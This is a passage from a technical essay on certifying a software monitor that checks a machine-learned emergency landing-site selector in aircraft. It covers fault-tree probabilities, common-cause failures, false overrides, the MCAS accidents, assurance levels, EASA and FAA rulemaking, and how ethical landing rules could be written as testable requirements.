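The miss rate also has to include times when the monitor is dead and nobody knows it. Suppose its hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it has failed is about

10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³.

The FAA generally accepts one in 1,000 as a limit for a serious hidden failure, but in its own example, a hidden failure of that probability is acceptable only if the other failure needed for a catastrophe occurs no more than about once in a million hours. The network's bad choices are a hundred times more frequent. If the monitor tested itself at the start of every two-hour flight, the probability of a hidden failure would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Hidden failures alone would then contribute 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to the probability of a catastrophe. That is still above the 10⁻⁹ limit implied by the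 FAA's example, so the monitor would need to test itself almost continuously.

This calculation treats a bad proposal as one failure and a failed monitor as another. An authority could object that the network's mistakes are present from delivery and appear when certain weather or scenery triggers them. The failed monitor would then be the only failure, and section 25.1309 does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA makes limited exceptions for protective systems such as cargo-fire detection. It may accept a single failure that removes the protection if that failure meets the criteria for a major condition. The monitor is only weakly comparable to such systems, because a fire is an outside event and the network is equipment that the manufacturer chose to install. Adding a second, independent monitoring channel would be safer.

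### Causes that defeat both

The multiplication is valid only if the network's mistakes and the monitor's misses are independent. Suppose 1 per cent of the bad choices come from a stale map that the monitor also uses. If the map still shows an open field where there is now a housing estate, the network proposes it and the monitor approves it. The rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × P(missed detection)).

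Even if the monitor caught every other bad choice, the first term would still be 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target. Improving the monitor's software cannot reduce this term while the monitor depends on that map. An independent check, such as a current map from another supplier, would have to catch 999 in 1,000 stale-map cases to bring the term down to 10⁻⁹, which would still use the entire allowance.

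Engineers look for such connections in three ways. In zonal safety analysis, they examine equipment installed close together, and might find that one leaking pipe could soak both computers. In particular risk analysis, they consider outside events, such as a bird strike that breaks both the network's camera and the monitor's sensor. In common mode analysis, they check whether events they assumed to be independent really are, and consider errors in specification, design and maintenance. The FAA expressly includes causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard. It also warns of obscure faults, such as an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal that prevents the monitor from detecting a problem.

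Common mode analysis would cover the stale map. It would also cover the drifting satellite receiver in Khan and Yairi's drone case if the planner and the ethics module both relied on it.

Shared definitions are harder to find because they do not appear in a wiring diagram. If the same team labels the images that train the network and writes the monitor's rules, and never thinks of overhead cables, both the network and the monitor will accept a field with cables across it. FAA guidance lists requirements errors as a possible common cause, so an applicant should look for them. Because nobody can calculate the probability of an overlooked hazard, the applicant can only argue that separate teams or sources make a shared omission unlikely.

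### False overrides

A tree that contains only missed detections makes a strict monitor look better than it is. The monitor can also cause a catastrophe by blocking a good decision, if the backup then does something worse. Suppose the network makes ten decisions an hour, the monitor wrongly blocks one good decision in 10,000, and one of these false overrides in 1,000 is catastrophic. That branch contributes

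10 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The complete illustrative tree is:

| Branch | Calculation | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses a bad choice by itself | 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Stale map misleads both | 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Monitor blocks a good choice | 10 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of these | Sum | About 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 2,000 times the target, although the monitor meets the requirement for missed detections. A stricter threshold could raise the total further. If it halved missed detections but doubled false overrides, the missed-detection branch would fall by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the false-override branch would rise by 10⁻⁶.

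The harm from a false override depends on when it happens. In cruise, the backup may simply hold the present course, and the chance of a catastrophe could be far below one in 1,000. In a glide, it could be one in two. If such emergencies occur once in 100,000 flight hours and the network proposes one good site in each, the allowed probability of a false override is

10⁻⁹ ÷ (10⁻⁵ × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁴,

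or one in 5,000, and only if nothing else uses part of the allowance. A designer could set different thresholds for cruise and for emergencies, but would then have to assess the hazard of the monitor using the wrong one.

### MCAS and a misjudged intervention

Engineers can badly misjudge an automatic intervention even when it involves no AI, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aeroplane would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. False readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aeroplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

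Boeing's hazard assessment had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it with controls they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing instruments, so the crews had to diagnose several apparent problems at once.

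A major condition is allowed to result from a single failure, and its target is 10,000 times less strict than the target for a catastrophic one, so MCAS's reliance on one sensor did not by itself conflict with its grade. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

The unwanted activation of MCAS resembles a false override, even though MCAS was not a decision monitor, because software acted on a danger that did not exist. Engineers who assess a monitor could repeat Boeing's mistake if they assume that an alert crew will cancel a wrong veto. They would need to test that assumption with both the fault that produced the veto and every other alarm that fault sets off. In its current guidance, the FAA asks applicants to consider what happens if the crew does nothing or reacts late. The guidance also implements Congress's instruction,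 in a law passed after the accidents, that applicants clearly document pilot response times.

### May a measured error rate enter the tree?

The fault tree used a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for the network's catastrophic proposals. Engineers conventionally leave such a number out and rely on the assurance level instead. Pai (2025) argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a learned component's wrong answers can have a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

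Pai's argument starts from a frozen, deterministic network. In service, inputs arrive with certain frequencies. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore the combined frequency of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(wrong) = Σ P(x) × w(x),

where w(x) is 1 if the network answers input x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly.

The formula is sound, but it applies equally to an ordinary program with a bug. The better reason to treat networks differently is practical. Developers cannot correct a network's wrong answers one by one, as they do bugs, and a network that misses one picture in ten fails often enough for them to measure the failure rate. Pai's network is deterministic and does not adapt, so this dispute is not explained by the mismatch that *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes between standards that assume deterministic behaviour and AI that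 is adaptive and non-deterministic.

Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineers had no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine learning. They noted that one group claimed to have determined them for a safety-critical aviation use but had not published enough of its method for others to examine it.

Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are also watching for signs, so the loss of a warning is a minor failure condition, with a target of one in 1,000 per flight hour. After dividing that target among the possible causes and allowing for two signs on an average flight, Pai gives the learned component a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

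The network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves some margin. A safety target for the aircraft has thus become a number that developers can test: the network must find the sign in at least 90 per cent of images.

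Pai also calculates how many test images the developers need. The gap between 0.124 and 0.1 is 0.024, and Pai allows half of it, 0.012, as the error in the measured rate. To keep the chance of a larger error below one in 1,000, they need

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

independent images. Twelve frames of the same sign would not count as 12, because they are nearly the same picture.

The similarity of successive frames is also the main weakness of the derivation. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides the sign in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, it would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

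Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends assuming independence as a way to write requirements. Pai argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so the numbers are minimum requirements, and developers must then verify the component with realistic, correlated images. This verification matters most, because a network can meet the 90 per cent requirement and still miss far too many signs. Developers would have to test the limit on missed signs directly, and 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss, which is a large but feasible number.

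The same shortcut would be dangerous for a catastrophic condition. With p = 0.02, the formula gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a network that missed one image in 50 would appear to miss only about one sign in a billion. Applying the formula to a decision monitor that checked the same field 12 times could give an equally misleading figure.

Pai's calculation also covers only missed signs. Pai plans to add false detections later and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them. For a monitor that can take control, leaving out false detections would remove the whole false-override branch from the analysis.

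The fault tree could reasonably include a measured rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, but not a claim of 10⁻⁹ for the network alone. About 30,000 hours of representative operation without a catastrophic proposal would support the 10⁻⁴ rate. That rate holds only while conditions in service resemble those in the test. Pai notes that the probability may drift if the inputs change, as they would if an aeroplane tested in Arizona began to fly over snow.

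Pai expects authorities to come to require this kind of link between safety targets and a model's performance, and cites a proposal by EASA that does not explain how to derive the requirements. Parts of Pai's work have informed the joint committee on machine learning. The committee's standard is still a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG 114*.

### Assurance levels for the monitor and the network

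The engineers also have to assign assurance levels, regardless of the numbers in the tree, because a monitor whose hardware has never failed can still contain a wrong rule. They identify which parts would have to go wrong together to produce the failure condition. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation at an FAA conference, calls such a group a "functional failure set". A set may have one or more members, and a member can go wrong through a random failure or a systematic error.

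If one part alone could cause a catastrophe, its developers must work to level A. If a catastrophe would require mistakes in two independent parts, ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the system guidance, lets the applicant develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. In comments on a 2016 EASA proposal, Airbus asked for the guidance to state that applicants could take credit for a system's architecture.

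For the landing-site function, a level A monitor with a level C network is more attractive than level B for both. Level B for both would reduce the work on the monitor, which developers can write as ordinary software, and increase the work on the network, for which they have no settled method at any demanding level.

Fenn and colleagues confirm that current practice allows this split for conventional software. The applicant may claim the reduction only once, so if it has already lowered the function's level because pilots or another system provide protection, it cannot lower it again because of the monitor. Fenn and colleagues extend the split to a learned function under strict conditions about detection and separation, but they doubt that anyone can fully meet them.

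With a level A monitor, a learned component can in principle be assigned level C, subject to the upper limit that the current drafts place on machine learning. The developers must still show that the network meets level C, and they cannot do so by tracing its weights to requirements.

The reduction also depends on the two functions being independent, and running them on separate computers is not enough. They need different requirements, so that one wrong assumption does not affect both, and their developers need to work separately enough not to repeat the same design mistake. The stale map undermines this independence because it can make the network and the monitor fail together, so it forms a functional failure set with a single member. The manufacturer would have to develop the map data with the rigour appropriate to a catastrophic condition, or add a source that does not share its errors.

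A level A label does not establish the miss rate of one in 100,000 either. Part of that rate comes from hardware failures, for which engineers have records. Part may come from programming errors, for which they have no rate. The rest comes from the limits of a monitor working as designed, such as a sensor that cannot detect thin wires at dusk. Engineers could measure those limits much as Pai measures missed signs, but they would face the same questions about independence and changing conditions.

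### The final assessment

In the final assessment, the applicant replaces the early estimates with evidence from the finished design. The FAA wants to see each failure condition with its grade and probability, the basis for the grade, the precautions against common causes, and any crew action the analysis assumes. The applicant must also justify its assumptions. If it cannot validate data that the result depends on, it should add margin or show that the uncertainty would not change the conclusion.

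The illustrative tree would fail that last test. Its result depends heavily on the guess that a stale map causes 1 per cent of the bad choices. If the true share were 0.01 per cent, that branch would still contribute 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. An applicant could not solve the problem by estimating the share better and would have to change the design. The tree also assumes a settled definition of a catastrophic choice. If the authority later decided that flying low over a crowded beach was catastrophic, the engineers would have to recalculate the rates for both the network and the monitor.

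*New Publication* (Taylor, 2026) announced on 8 December 2026 that EUROCAE had published a report on the challenges of applying ARP4754B and ARP4761A to emerging aviation technology. In it, the committees behind these methods assess whether the two documents suit new aircraft designs and uses, and identify where applicants may need to tailor them. They also propose further work to supplement the documents while keeping their underlying principles. Because this is a report on difficulties, an applicant with a decision monitor would still have to agree any tailoring with the authority.

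## New rules for the learned component being monitored

A level A monitor may allow the manufacturer to develop the field-spotting network only to level C, but DO-178C offers no workable way to show that the network meets even that level. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for showing this, EASA has proposed regulations, and the FAA is settling its requirements one project at a time.

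### Where DO-178C stops working

An engineer can write down the requirements for a usable runway, but nobody can do this for a usable field. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour of a learned component emerges from its training data rather than from written requirements. If no training image shows overhead cables, the developers have left out a requirement, and an inspector who reads only the written requirements will not notice the omission.

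A second problem is that a network may have millions of weights, and no requirement gives the right value for any of them. A checker can compare the weights in Khan and Yairi's landing score with approved values, but for a network it can confirm only that the file on the aircraft matches the one that training produced.

Structural coverage stops being informative because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can complete it. The code of a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, and every image goes through all of it. In a common design, each artificial neuron then passes on its total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise:

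output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Even if a programmer writes that choice as a decision in the code, one image will usually give some neurons a positive output and others zero. The decision is then true for some neurons and false for others, which satisfies MC/DC because it has only one condition. Suppose one set of weights classifies floodwater correctly and another classifies it as grass. Both sets run on the same code, so the same test image gives 100 per cent coverage for both networks.

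SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019 to study these problems. Its *Statement of Concerns* (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022) came out in April 2021, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two organizations to the FAA. The committee concluded that traditional development assurance alone is not sufficient for machine learning.

The committee's concerns extend beyond software to the system-level guidance. A conventional autopilot relies on the position it receives, but a network might supply a wrong position one time in 100, and designers have to allow for that error. The committee also doubted that developers could tell when they had enough training data, or predict unintended behaviour with the usual checks. EASA and the FAA have endorsed these concerns.

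### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to training. Developers have to show that they found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. They also have to show that it generalises, meaning that it works on inputs that were not in its training data, and that it is robust, so that a smear on the lens, for example, does not make it classify a wood as a meadow.

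Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA and the joint committee add a second V for the learning process, forming a W.

System engineers first set requirements for the landing-site network, which might include rejecting 99 per cent of obstructed fields. They also define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work, such as daylight, no snow and heights between 1,000 and 5,000 feet. Developers then use this domain to decide which data to collect, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains.

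Next, they check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and that the sets for training and testing are separate. EASA wants evidence that the domain has no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), it suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the density of the data and the stability of the model in each. If developers divide each of k conditions into m ranges, they have

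number of boxes = mᵏ.

If six conditions, such as height, haze, sun angle, slope, soil and crop, are each divided into ten ranges, there are a million boxes. With ten conditions, there are ten billion. Nobody can photograph fields for all of them, so the developers would have to argue that many combinations never occur or that the component behaves alike in neighbouring boxes.

The developers then train the network on the ground and record how they produced each version, so that an auditor can trace an anomaly back to the data. They measure the trained network's performance on independent data. EASA also asks for a "quantifiable generalisation bound", a limit on how far performance in service may differ from the measured performance. Pai's margin of 0.012 on the measured error rate for taxiway signs is a simple example, and it holds only if the images in service come from the same mix of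 conditions as the test images.

Halfway through the W, the developers have a trained model on a powerful ground computer and must move it to a smaller computer on the aircraft. If they round the weights to save memory, a field that scored 0.51 against a threshold of 0.50 may score 0.49. EASA therefore expects them to document each conversion and show that it did not degrade the model. Programmers implement the model under DO-178C, and hardware engineers follow DO-254, the equivalent guidance for electronics. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that testers cannot confirm that the installed model still matches the trained one by testing a single software or hardware item, so they have to check this after integration.

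EASA does not always require developers to qualify their training tools, but they must do so if they want credit for the training process itself, for example by arguing that it reliably produces safe models. EASA prefers them to rely on the finished, frozen model as far as possible.

Tests cannot cover every possible picture of a field. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes this point about large input spaces in general, and researchers have turned to formal proof. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks take a few measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can state a property like "if the other aircraft is far away, do not order a turn". A similar property for camera images would need a mathematical description of a flooded field, and developers may be using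 a network because they lack one.

### A layer between ARP4754B and DO-178C

The joint committee is turning learning assurance into a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Under the draft, system engineers follow ARP4754B until they assign a function to a "machine learning constituent". A constituent consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and developers treat it as a single entity for assurance. They complete the learning steps for the constituent and then implement it under DO-178C and DO-254. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the guidance for constituents to DO-297, which covers computers shared by several aircraft functions. The draft doesn't change ARP4754B or DO-178C.

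A decision monitor with fixed rules would normally stay outside the learned constituent as conventional software, and its developers could work to level A in the usual way. If the monitor includes an autoencoder, as Khan and Yairi's health module may, that part becomes a learned constituent too. The first issue of the standard covers nothing above level C, so an applicant could not use it for a learned part of a level A monitor. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

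The first issue covers networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen, in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic systems. It leaves out human factors and information security.

In its presentation to the FAA, the committee described a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and attributed random failure only to the hardware. This follows the convention that Pai departs from. But the committee also called its approach performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. A network that must find 90 per cent of "No Entry" signs is therefore correct if it finds 92 per cent. It misses the other 8 per cent even though no part has broken and no requirement has been violated. The surrounding system has to handle those misses, for example with a monitor.

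The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 30 June 2027 as the date for three companion reports. These cover use cases, supporting information, and what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. Early applicants may therefore have the standard six months before the committee's examples of how to apply it.

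### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI by the role people play, and it treats the severity of a failure separately. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels. The table splits the highest level in two, and the examples apply the levels to the landing-site function.

| EASA level | People's role | Possible version of the function |
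|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Nobody interacts with it directly, and it has no link to decisions | Sorts terrain images on the ground |
| 1: assistance | The pilot decides | Highlights or ranks fields on a map |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | The AI decides or acts while people oversee it | Steers towards a field while an alert crew supervises |
| 3A: advanced automation | A person can override the AI | Someone on the ground can cancel its choice by radio |
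| 3B: advanced automation | Nobody can override the AI | Flies to a field with both pilots unconscious |

The levels depend on human oversight, so a decision monitor would not move the function to a lower level. A network that nobody can override is at Level 3B even if software checks every decision it makes.

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for trustworthy AI, including assurance, human factors and an ethics-based assessment. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rules apply to systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

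An aircraft manufacturer cannot tell from the proposal alone how to comply. A second proposal is meant to fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, and Ryan described it in September as still to come. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling, along with the related certification specifications.

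In the meantime, EASA deals with individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. It bases these conditions on its concept papers. The second paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment from 3 June to 12 August 2026. It adds Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, so it is the first to cover the landing-site function with an unconscious crew. It also adds reinforcement learning, which Khan and Yairi want to use for adaptive ethics modules, and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicit rules or facts.

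Adding symbolic AI to the monitor could bring the monitor itself under EASA's AI guidance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that EASA counts as AI. Simply comparing a route with a no-fly zone probably doesn't count, but Khan and Yairi's event manager might, because it looks for the action with the highest utility. Its developers could then have to satisfy the AI requirements as well as DO-178C, even though they wrote every rule by hand.

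In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that human operators must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that might grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This position would rule out both Level 2 and Level 3 on the flight deck. It is strongest for ordinary flights, where a competent crew is available to decide. If both pilots are unconscious, an automatic decision may be the only one possible.

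### The link to the EU's AI Act

EASA's timetable depends partly on the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 108 of the Act applies these requirements to aviation indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the rule-makers and will affect manufacturers through the rules they write.

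Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. It originally covered six articles of the aviation regulation. A 2026 EU regulation extended the duty in what it calls a technical correction, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more articles. The amending regulation also states that the Commission should respect aviation's technical peculiarities and leave its existing authorities and approval procedures alone, so EASA keeps its role.

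The requirements include human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with a function that has to work when no human can respond. The Commission is only obliged to take the requirements into account, so it could accept a substitute. Level 3 rules would have to specify whether a software monitor qualifies, which is still an open question.

### Monitoring in service

EASA's proposal does require monitoring, but of a slower kind than vetoing the network's decisions in flight. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. The network may not learn in operation, and the manufacturer has to introduce every retrained version through a controlled change. In its conference paper, EASA also suggests asking applicants how they will detect drifting data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour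 after deployment.

Staff on the ground could do all of this with recordings from completed flights. A decision monitor would still be useful to them, because each proposal it blocks is a data point. Take the fault tree's illustrative rate of one catastrophic proposal per 10,000 flight hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

1,000 × 3,000 ÷ 12 = 250,000 hours a month

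250,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 25 catastrophic proposals a month.

If new housing on old fields doubled the rate, the monitors would block about 50 proposals in the first month, and the manufacturer would notice. But if the monitors used the same out-of-date map as the network, they would pass the extra proposals, and the count would stay near 25 even though the danger had grown. If a network works only in emergencies, and these occur once per 100,000 hours, the whole fleet would produce two or three cases a month, too few to reveal a change quickly.

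### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA has published no counterpart to EASA's proposed rules, but its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. Applicants should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly insufficient. They should start with low-risk functions and move to higher-risk ones as experience accumulates. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and will approve learned AI first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers and developers remain accountable for what it does.

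The details come from individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace brought the FAA a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Darren Cofer, one of the three engineers who report the case, works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

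The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is of limited help for the landing-site network. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at level D, so nobody had to decide what to put in its place. Collins could also presumably check the network's output against the correct answer from the older algorithm for any combination of weight, wind and temperature, but no algorithm can supply the correct answer for a photograph of a field.

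In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the properties of a finished model that it wants applicants to specify and prove. They include how closely its output agrees with the expected output, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in that figure, and its behaviour both inside and outside the operational design domain. The data must also cover the valid range of every input. Another property is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly:

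sensitivity = (change in output) ÷ (change in input).

If one extra knot of headwind makes the adviser recommend a level 4,000 feet lower, the pilot has reason to distrust it, even if both recommendations are close to the best available. For the landing-site network, developers might shift the image by a few pixels and check that the network still chooses the same field.

### Process or finished product

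The FAA's main worry about the draft standard is that it emphasises how developers build a model more than how well the deployed model performs. EASA mainly worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. The authorities differ less than this suggests, because EASA also asks for performance measurements and error bounds, and the FAA looked at how Collins trained its network.

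Each kind of evidence catches mistakes that the other misses. If the people who label the images mark flooded fields as dry in both the training set and the test set, the network will do very well in its tests, and only a review of the data would reveal the error. A team could also follow every step of the W and still produce a network that fails in low sun, which a good test would reveal. The FAA's emphasis is more immediately useful for the fault tree of a monitored aircraft, because the engineers need a measured rate of bad proposals, which a record of careful work can't supply.

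The routes also differ in what an applicant can know in advance. EASA's published objectives let a manufacturer plan years ahead, although the rules and the standard behind them are unfinished. The FAA can approve something sooner, but an issue paper applies only to one applicant, and the next may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a manufacturer that must satisfy both authorities separately may find machine learning too expensive to use. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement.

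Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA was in the group that helped prepare EASA's first proposal. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that leaders of the two agencies will regularly review their work on certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

### Does a monitor earn any credit?

Neither route clearly gives credit for a monitor, for example by lowering the network's assurance level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system". The component must meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

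That sentence is ambiguous, because under ARP4754B engineers take the architecture into account when they assign the level. If an independent level A monitor justifies level C for the network, the developers could meet level C in full and claim no further reduction. EASA might accept this, or it might hold that a learned component cannot benefit from the split at all. The joint committee's presentation is just as ambiguous. In it, the committee rules out the draft standard if the functional hazard assessment results in a level higher than C, but doesn't specify whether that is the level before or after credit for the architecture.

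A manufacturer might also offer the monitor in place of evidence it cannot produce, such as an explanation of why the network ranks one field above another. EASA is more receptive to this. It expects additional safety measures when developers cannot fully explain a model's internal logic, and it is exploring runtime monitors as a possible means of compliance. But EASA could end up requiring a monitor for approval without reducing the manufacturer's other work.

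The FAA did not reduce its requirements for the Collins network even though the network was only a small part of a larger system. An attentive pilot provided the protection in that case, so the project did not test how much credit the FAA would give a software monitor. Because the FAA prefers existing processes, an applicant could reasonably request the usual split between a level A monitor and a level C network. The FAA would answer in an issue paper.

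Whether the draft standard covers the landing-site network depends on how the authorities read the limit. If the limit applies after the split, the network is at the top of the permitted range. If it applies before, the network starts at level A, because its choice can kill everyone on board, and even a perfect monitor would not bring it within the standard's scope.

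## Ethical rules as certification requirements

Even if the authorities accepted both the field-spotting network and the monitor that checks it, someone would still have to write the rules that the monitor enforces. Some of those rules would concern obligations to the people the aircraft puts at risk. Khan and Yairi want a certification standard to cover these ethical rules. That is possible only if engineers can write them as requirements and someone has the authority to approve them.

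### What makes a requirement ethical

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 builds on the work of an expert group that advised the European Commission. The group expected a trustworthy AI system to be lawful, follow ethical principles and be technically robust. It noted that existing laws often reflect ethics and robustness to some extent, but that fully achieving them may take more than legal compliance.

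An ethical requirement here means one that limits or ranks what a function may do to people for a reason other than the safety targets or the law. Suppose two versions of the landing-site function would lead to the same number of deaths over the life of a fleet, but nearly all the dead would be passengers with one version and people on the ground with the other. The severity grades do not distinguish between the two versions, so a manufacturer that prefers one on principle has adopted an ethical requirement. If a law later required that preference, the requirement would become a legal one, although the code and the tests would stay the same.

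People also settle disputes about safety, legal and ethical requirements differently. An engineer can show that a safety requirement is inadequate if the harm would happen more often than the target allows, and a lawyer can check a legal requirement against the regulation. Someone who objects to an ethical requirement also needs facts, such as how many people use a park on a Sunday, but two reviewers who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the aircraft should land there.

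### Prohibitions, limits and weights

Ethical requirements for an aircraft can take three forms, which differ in how much a tester can establish:

| Form | Example | What testers can check | What someone has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never land among people if an empty site is within reach | Whether the monitor blocks every forbidden action it is shown | The list of forbidden actions and the exceptions |
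| Numerical limit | Keep each bystander's chance of death below 1 in 100 | Whether the estimated risk stays below the limit, and how good the estimate is | The limit, and whose risk counts |
| Weight | Count a bystander's death as twice as bad as a passenger's | Whether the program applies the weight correctly | The weight |

Prohibitions are the easiest to test, provided that the aircraft can observe what they refer to. "Never land among people" needs a sensor that can find people, and a rule against landing "disrespectfully" would need a definition before anyone could test it. A set of prohibitions can also leave the aircraft with nothing to do. If A is the set of actions available and each Vᵢ(a) is 1 when action a breaks rule i and 0 otherwise, the permitted actions are

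P = {a in A : Vᵢ(a) = 0 for every rule i}.

If an aeroplane loses thrust over a city, P may be empty, meaning that every available action is forbidden. The aeroplane will still come down somewhere, so the designer needs a further rule for choosing among the forbidden actions.

A numerical limit needs a model of the risk, and testers can compare that model with population counts and accident data. The designer must also decide what the limit applies to. Suppose an aircraft can reach a beach with 200 people on it, each of whom would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed, or a field with one farm worker, who would have a 1 in 20 chance. The expected deaths are

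beach: 200 × 0.001 = 0.2

field: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

A limit of 1 in 100 on any one person's risk of death would allow the beach and forbid the field, while a limit of 0.1 total expected deaths would do the reverse. A tester can confirm that the monitor applies either limit, but choosing between protecting the most exposed person and protecting the group is an ethical decision.

Weights leave the most for someone to approve. Let k be the number of passenger deaths that count as much as one bystander's death. Suppose a park would cost 0.5 expected passenger deaths and 0.2 expected bystander deaths, while a reservoir would cost 1.1 passenger deaths and none on the ground. The aircraft chooses the park if

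0.5 + 0.2k < 1.1, which means k < 3.

A reviewer can at least challenge a weight stated this way, by asking whether the public would accept 0.6 extra passenger deaths to avoid 0.2 on the ground. Testers can also look for contradictions. If an authority approves the park in this case, it implies that k is below 3. If it then prefers the reservoir in a second case, identical except that the reservoir would cause 1.3 passenger deaths, it implies that k is above 4. No single weight fits both answers, and the test can't show which one is wrong, so the authority must change one of them or accept that the formula leaves out something it cares about.

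### An argument for certifying ethical conduct

The case for an ethical standard rests on an argument that Khan and Yairi do not set out in full but that their proposal needs:

1. Certification needs requirements that people can check.
2. Engineers can write some ethical constraints as requirements of that kind.
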